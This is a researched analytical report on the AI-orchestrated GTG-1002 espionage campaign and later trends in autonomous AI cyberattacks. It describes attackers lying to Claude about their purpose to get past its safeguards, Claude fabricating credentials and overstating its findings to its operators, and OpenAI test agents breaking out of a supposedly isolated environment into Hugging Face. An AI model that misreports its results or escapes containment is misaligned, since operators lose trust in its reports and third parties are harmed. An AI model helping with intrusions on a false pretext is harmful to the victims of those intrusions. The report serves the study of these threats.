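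In the same report, Anthropic wrote that sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind an operation. One Chinese-speaking group it described had found previously unknown flaws in a major security product, and its members included two undergraduates at a university in Hunan. Anthropic had described GTG-1002 as professional and well resourced. Those qualities would now be weaker evidence of whether a state was involved, although the grounds Graham gave Congress didn't depend on them alone.

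Anthropic later called the 2025 campaign "suspected state-sponsored", which sounds more cautious than the flat statement in its November report. The wording probably doesn't mean Anthropic had become less sure, because it used the same phrase for state-linked groups in general in the September report, and "high confidence" had never meant certainty.

Anthropic still decides case by case what to publish. It says on its *Threat Intelligence* page that it shares what it has learned with governments, partners and the public "when relevant". David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, warned that companies will stop sharing such cases unless someone rewards or requires disclosure. Martin noted that the September report still lacked overall figures for how much misuse Anthropic detects.

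## What the case showed about fully autonomous attacks

In November 2025, Anthropic wrote that hallucinations, or false statements, by its model Claude were still an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Such attacks would run from break-in to theft with nobody checking results or approving the next stage. Claude reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check its claims.

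Anthropic's accounts differ on how often Claude made false claims. Anthropic wrote in the full report that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data", but in the post for general readers only that it "occasionally hallucinated credentials" or passed off public information as secret. A month later, Graham told Congress that the models "frequently hallucinated", and cited false credentials and false claims of success as examples, according to the hearing record of the House Committee on Homeland Security.

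The first two descriptions are compatible if Claude often exaggerated but rarely invented things. Graham's is harder to reconcile with them because he said Claude invented things "frequently", though he may have been using "hallucinated" loosely to include exaggeration. Anthropic has published no error rate, so outsiders can't tell whether one password in five was false or one in two hundred.

A false report does most damage in the middle of a long attack, because later steps build on it. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that Claude reports each step's result correctly 95 percent of the time and nobody checks. It would complete ten steps without a false report about 60 percent of the time, and twenty steps about 36 percent. GTG-1002's framework also carried Claude's notes from one session to the next, so a wrong entry could mislead another copy of Claude days later. The *International AI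 Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general risk when several agents work together. It adds that copies of one model may all fail in the same way, although evidence from systems in use is limited.

That calculation assumes that errors go unnoticed, but many can be caught. A simple program can try a password and discard it if the server refuses the login. The group's callback system similarly checked whether exploits worked. With a check like this after each step, a false report leads to a retry instead of ruining the whole attack.

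The check has to be independent of the model, though, because if Claude both tests a password and reports the result, it can misreport the test too. Anthropic has not explained how false passwords reached the operators even though, by its account, Claude tested credentials against the victims' systems, but misreported tests may be the reason.

Some claims are also much harder to test. An attacker can't query a server to confirm that a document is secret or that an intelligence service would want it. A login test won't reveal what Claude overlooked, such as valuable data in a database it reported as holding nothing of interest. Testing is also risky for the attacker, because repeated failed logins can alert the victim.

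How much hallucination limits an attacker therefore depends on the attacker's goal. A spy who needs to get into one particular ministry unnoticed can't risk many failed attempts, but a criminal who tries thousands of companies and needs only a few to pay can ignore most failures.

Graham described the need for human approval as a separate limit, saying the attack "still fundamentally required a human operator" at several points. Anthropic's evidence shows that the group put people at those points, but not that the framework would have failed without them. A state agency might want a person to approve a break-in at a foreign ministry even if its software were reliable.

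### Anthropic's forecast and its requests to Congress

Anthropic presented the campaign as part of a rapid change. In the general post, it repeated its recent argument that cybersecurity had reached an "inflection point", at which AI models had become useful to both attackers and defenders. It cited real attacks it had tracked and evaluations that showed cyber capabilities "doubling in six months". It added that groups with less experience and fewer resources could now potentially carry out attacks like this one, and that many more attackers would doubtless use the same techniques.

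The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, traced the "inflection point" to a statement Anthropic had made the month before, and reported that capabilities were doubling every six months. Anthropic's post describes a single doubling that had already happened. Doubling every six months would mean sixteenfold growth in two years.

Graham told Congress that models could not complete most basic cybersecurity tasks in 2023, began to do so reliably in 2024, and started to beat people in some competitions in 2025. He called the campaign "one data point on a trendline" and said that many existing models could soon conduct such an attack. But neither Graham nor Anthropic, in its two November documents, gave a date for fully autonomous attacks. Graham's forecast that "a country of geniuses in a data center" might be possible by late 2026 or early 2027 was about AI in general.

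Sceptics doubted that one campaign, which people supervised and in which most attempted break-ins failed, showed any trend in real attacks. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of cybercrime forums, discussed Anthropic's report among "eye-catching" individual cases. It warned that such cases may show only that someone experimented with a new tool, and that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major phenomenon. The sceptics had a good argument on the evidence available in November 2025, because Graham's trendline came mostly from tests of models and Anthropic had only a few real operations to compare with it, such as the extortion case of August 2025.

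Graham nevertheless used the case to support several requests. He asked Congress to write into law the work of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a body in the Commerce Department that tests new models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. He wanted stronger channels for AI companies and the government to share information about threats. He urged the industry to give defenders capable models, and he asked the government to keep restricting exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them.

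Of these requests, the campaign best supports threat sharing, because a group that Anthropic bans can open accounts with another AI company the next day. Testing before release would have done less to prevent this attack. Anthropic was already testing whether its models could hack, and GTG-1002 succeeded by lying to Claude about the purpose of the work.

The argument for chip controls is less direct. Graham argued that Anthropic could detect the group only because the group had to use an American model. If China could train equally good models, he warned, "We simply won't see the attacks coming." Anthropic also competes with Chinese AI developers, so the controls would also help its business.

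### What attackers did next

In their June 2026 study, Guru and colleagues found that GTG-1002 stood out for its orchestration, and they also tested whether other attackers were moving towards similar orchestration. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 and knew enough about to analyse in detail, and recorded 13,873 observations of malicious activity. They calculated each account's risk score by adding scores for the threat its user posed, how much Claude had contributed, and the actual or potential harm.

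The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 percent in the first six months to 56.1 percent in the second. Attackers also used Claude slightly less for phishing and building tools in advance, and slightly more for work inside a victim's network, such as listing user accounts and copying out data automatically.

This fits Anthropic's forecast, but the study is weak evidence on its own. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. They also picked accounts with detailed records instead of taking a random sample, so the percentages may not hold for attackers in general. The score measures how worrying an account's use of Claude was, not whether its attacks succeeded.

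The same data show how unusual GTG-1002 remained. About 69 percent of the accounts used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware, while few used it for lateral movement. Guru and colleagues found that this focus on the early stages of an attack stayed stable throughout the year.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that the operating model it had documented in November 2025 "has now proliferated across every class of actors we investigated", from state services to lone individuals. GTG-1002 had to build its own framework, but by then anyone could download a public one, such as PentAGI, that did much of the same work.

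Some of the new cases matched or exceeded the earlier campaign in scale. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model. In another case, affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for the cloud accounts of over 40 companies in about 34 hours. Anthropic wrote that AI agents did nearly all of that work.

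People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and worked out how to make money from what they had stolen. Some parts of the operations ran with nobody involved, including scheduled jobs that renewed stolen access and copied files from victims' cloud storage. But Anthropic cautioned that more autonomy did not mean more harm, because a person had directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins.

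Several of these attackers had also found ways around the hallucination problem. One group had Claude write exploits and test them on laboratory copies of the target product, revising the code until it worked. The criminal who targeted AI companies had a system that re-tested the agents' findings before adding them to a report. ShinyHunters affiliates checked stolen keys in batches before using or selling them. None of these methods required a model that hallucinated less, which suggests that engineering could partly overcome the obstacle Anthropic described in November.

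The September report can show that many kinds of attacker had adopted this way of working, but not how many attackers had done so. The phrase "every class of actors" would be true with only one case from each class, and Anthropic wrote that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it had found. The report is therefore compatible with the June study, in which few accounts used Claude deep inside a network.

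The prediction about less experienced groups is harder to assess. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* summarised Anthropic's message as AI having removed the skill advantage state hackers had over lone criminals. One of its examples was the Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates, but one of them had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, so the pair were hardly novices. The French-speaking activist, who worked alone and broke into at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations, is a better example.

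Hughes and colleagues looked for the same change without relying on an AI company's records. They collected 97,895 threads from cybercrime forums, dated from November 2022 to December 2025, sorted them by topic with software, and read about 3,200 themselves. They later extended the collection to July 2026. If AI were turning beginners into capable hackers, they expected to find forum users selling the tools or sharing guides to them.

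Hughes and colleagues concluded that up to mid-2026 there was "no empirical evidence of major structural disruption" to the hacking side of cybercrime. Beginners got less from AI coding assistants than from the ready-made scripts they already used, and most of the benefit went to people who could program. AI had made more difference to spam websites, social media bots and romance scams, where criminals already relied on automation. Forum members adopted Claude widely from January 2026, but mainly for ordinary programming, and newcomers complained that they still needed expertise to get anything useful from it.

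That conclusion goes somewhat further than their data. They studied forums that anyone can join, so the data leave out state hackers and the closed groups where professional criminals talk. Successful attackers also have little reason to advertise their methods, and free frameworks could reduce demand for paid tools on the forums. Still, the study is good evidence against one version of Anthropic's forecast, in which large numbers of unskilled people were already running attacks like GTG-1002's. Anthropic's cases suggest a smaller change, in which capable individuals and small groups attacked more victims than they could have handled by themselves.

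### How close attacks came to full autonomy

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported a real-world attack that was autonomous from start to finish. They cited problems beyond hallucination. In research settings, agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors without help. Bengio and colleagues were also unsure whether AI had increased the number or severity of attacks, since a rise in recorded attacks could come from better detection. Their evidence for a largely automated intrusion was Anthropic's November report, so they do not independently confirm Anthropic's account of it.

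Models improved quickly in controlled tests that year. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes results that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in March. In a simulated attack against a company, the leading public models at first got almost nowhere. A year and a half later their successors could complete more than half of it, at about £65 per attempt, though none finished. The best model completed nearly six times as many steps as the best one eighteen months earlier, which is a doubling about every seven months. This is close to Anthropic's figure, although scores can't keep doubling for long on a test with a fixed number of steps.

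By July the best models were finishing a test of this kind. British and American government testers used a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about twenty hours. The strongest American models completed it in six or seven attempts out of ten, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, completed it in one out of ten. In this simulation, neither hallucination nor the other weaknesses prevented a long intrusion without human help.

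Real targets would be harder to attack than the simulated network, which Woodward and Rogoyski describe as weakly defended. The testers had also switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The National Cyber Security Centre had found that attacks by AI models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. The attackers in Anthropic's September report also had weaker tools, since Anthropic found no cyber operation that used its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. This may be one reason criminals and spies still supervised their agents, while the best models could finish the test alone.

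Kimi K3 trailed the American models, which fits Graham's argument for chip controls but doesn't prove that the controls were the cause. But Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the test. A group that ran its own copy would leave no records with an AI company, so the kind of monitoring that exposed GTG-1002 would not work.

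In August 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, described how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, with no human attacker directing them. In that respect the break-in came closer to full autonomy than GTG-1002's campaign, but no criminal or government had targeted Hugging Face or planned to profit from the intrusion. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability, with reduced safeguards, in an environment it wrongly believed was isolated. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore treat the incident mainly as a failure of containment. Developers can reduce that risk by isolating their tests properly, but this would not stop a group like GTG-1002, which deliberately sends agents into other people's networks.
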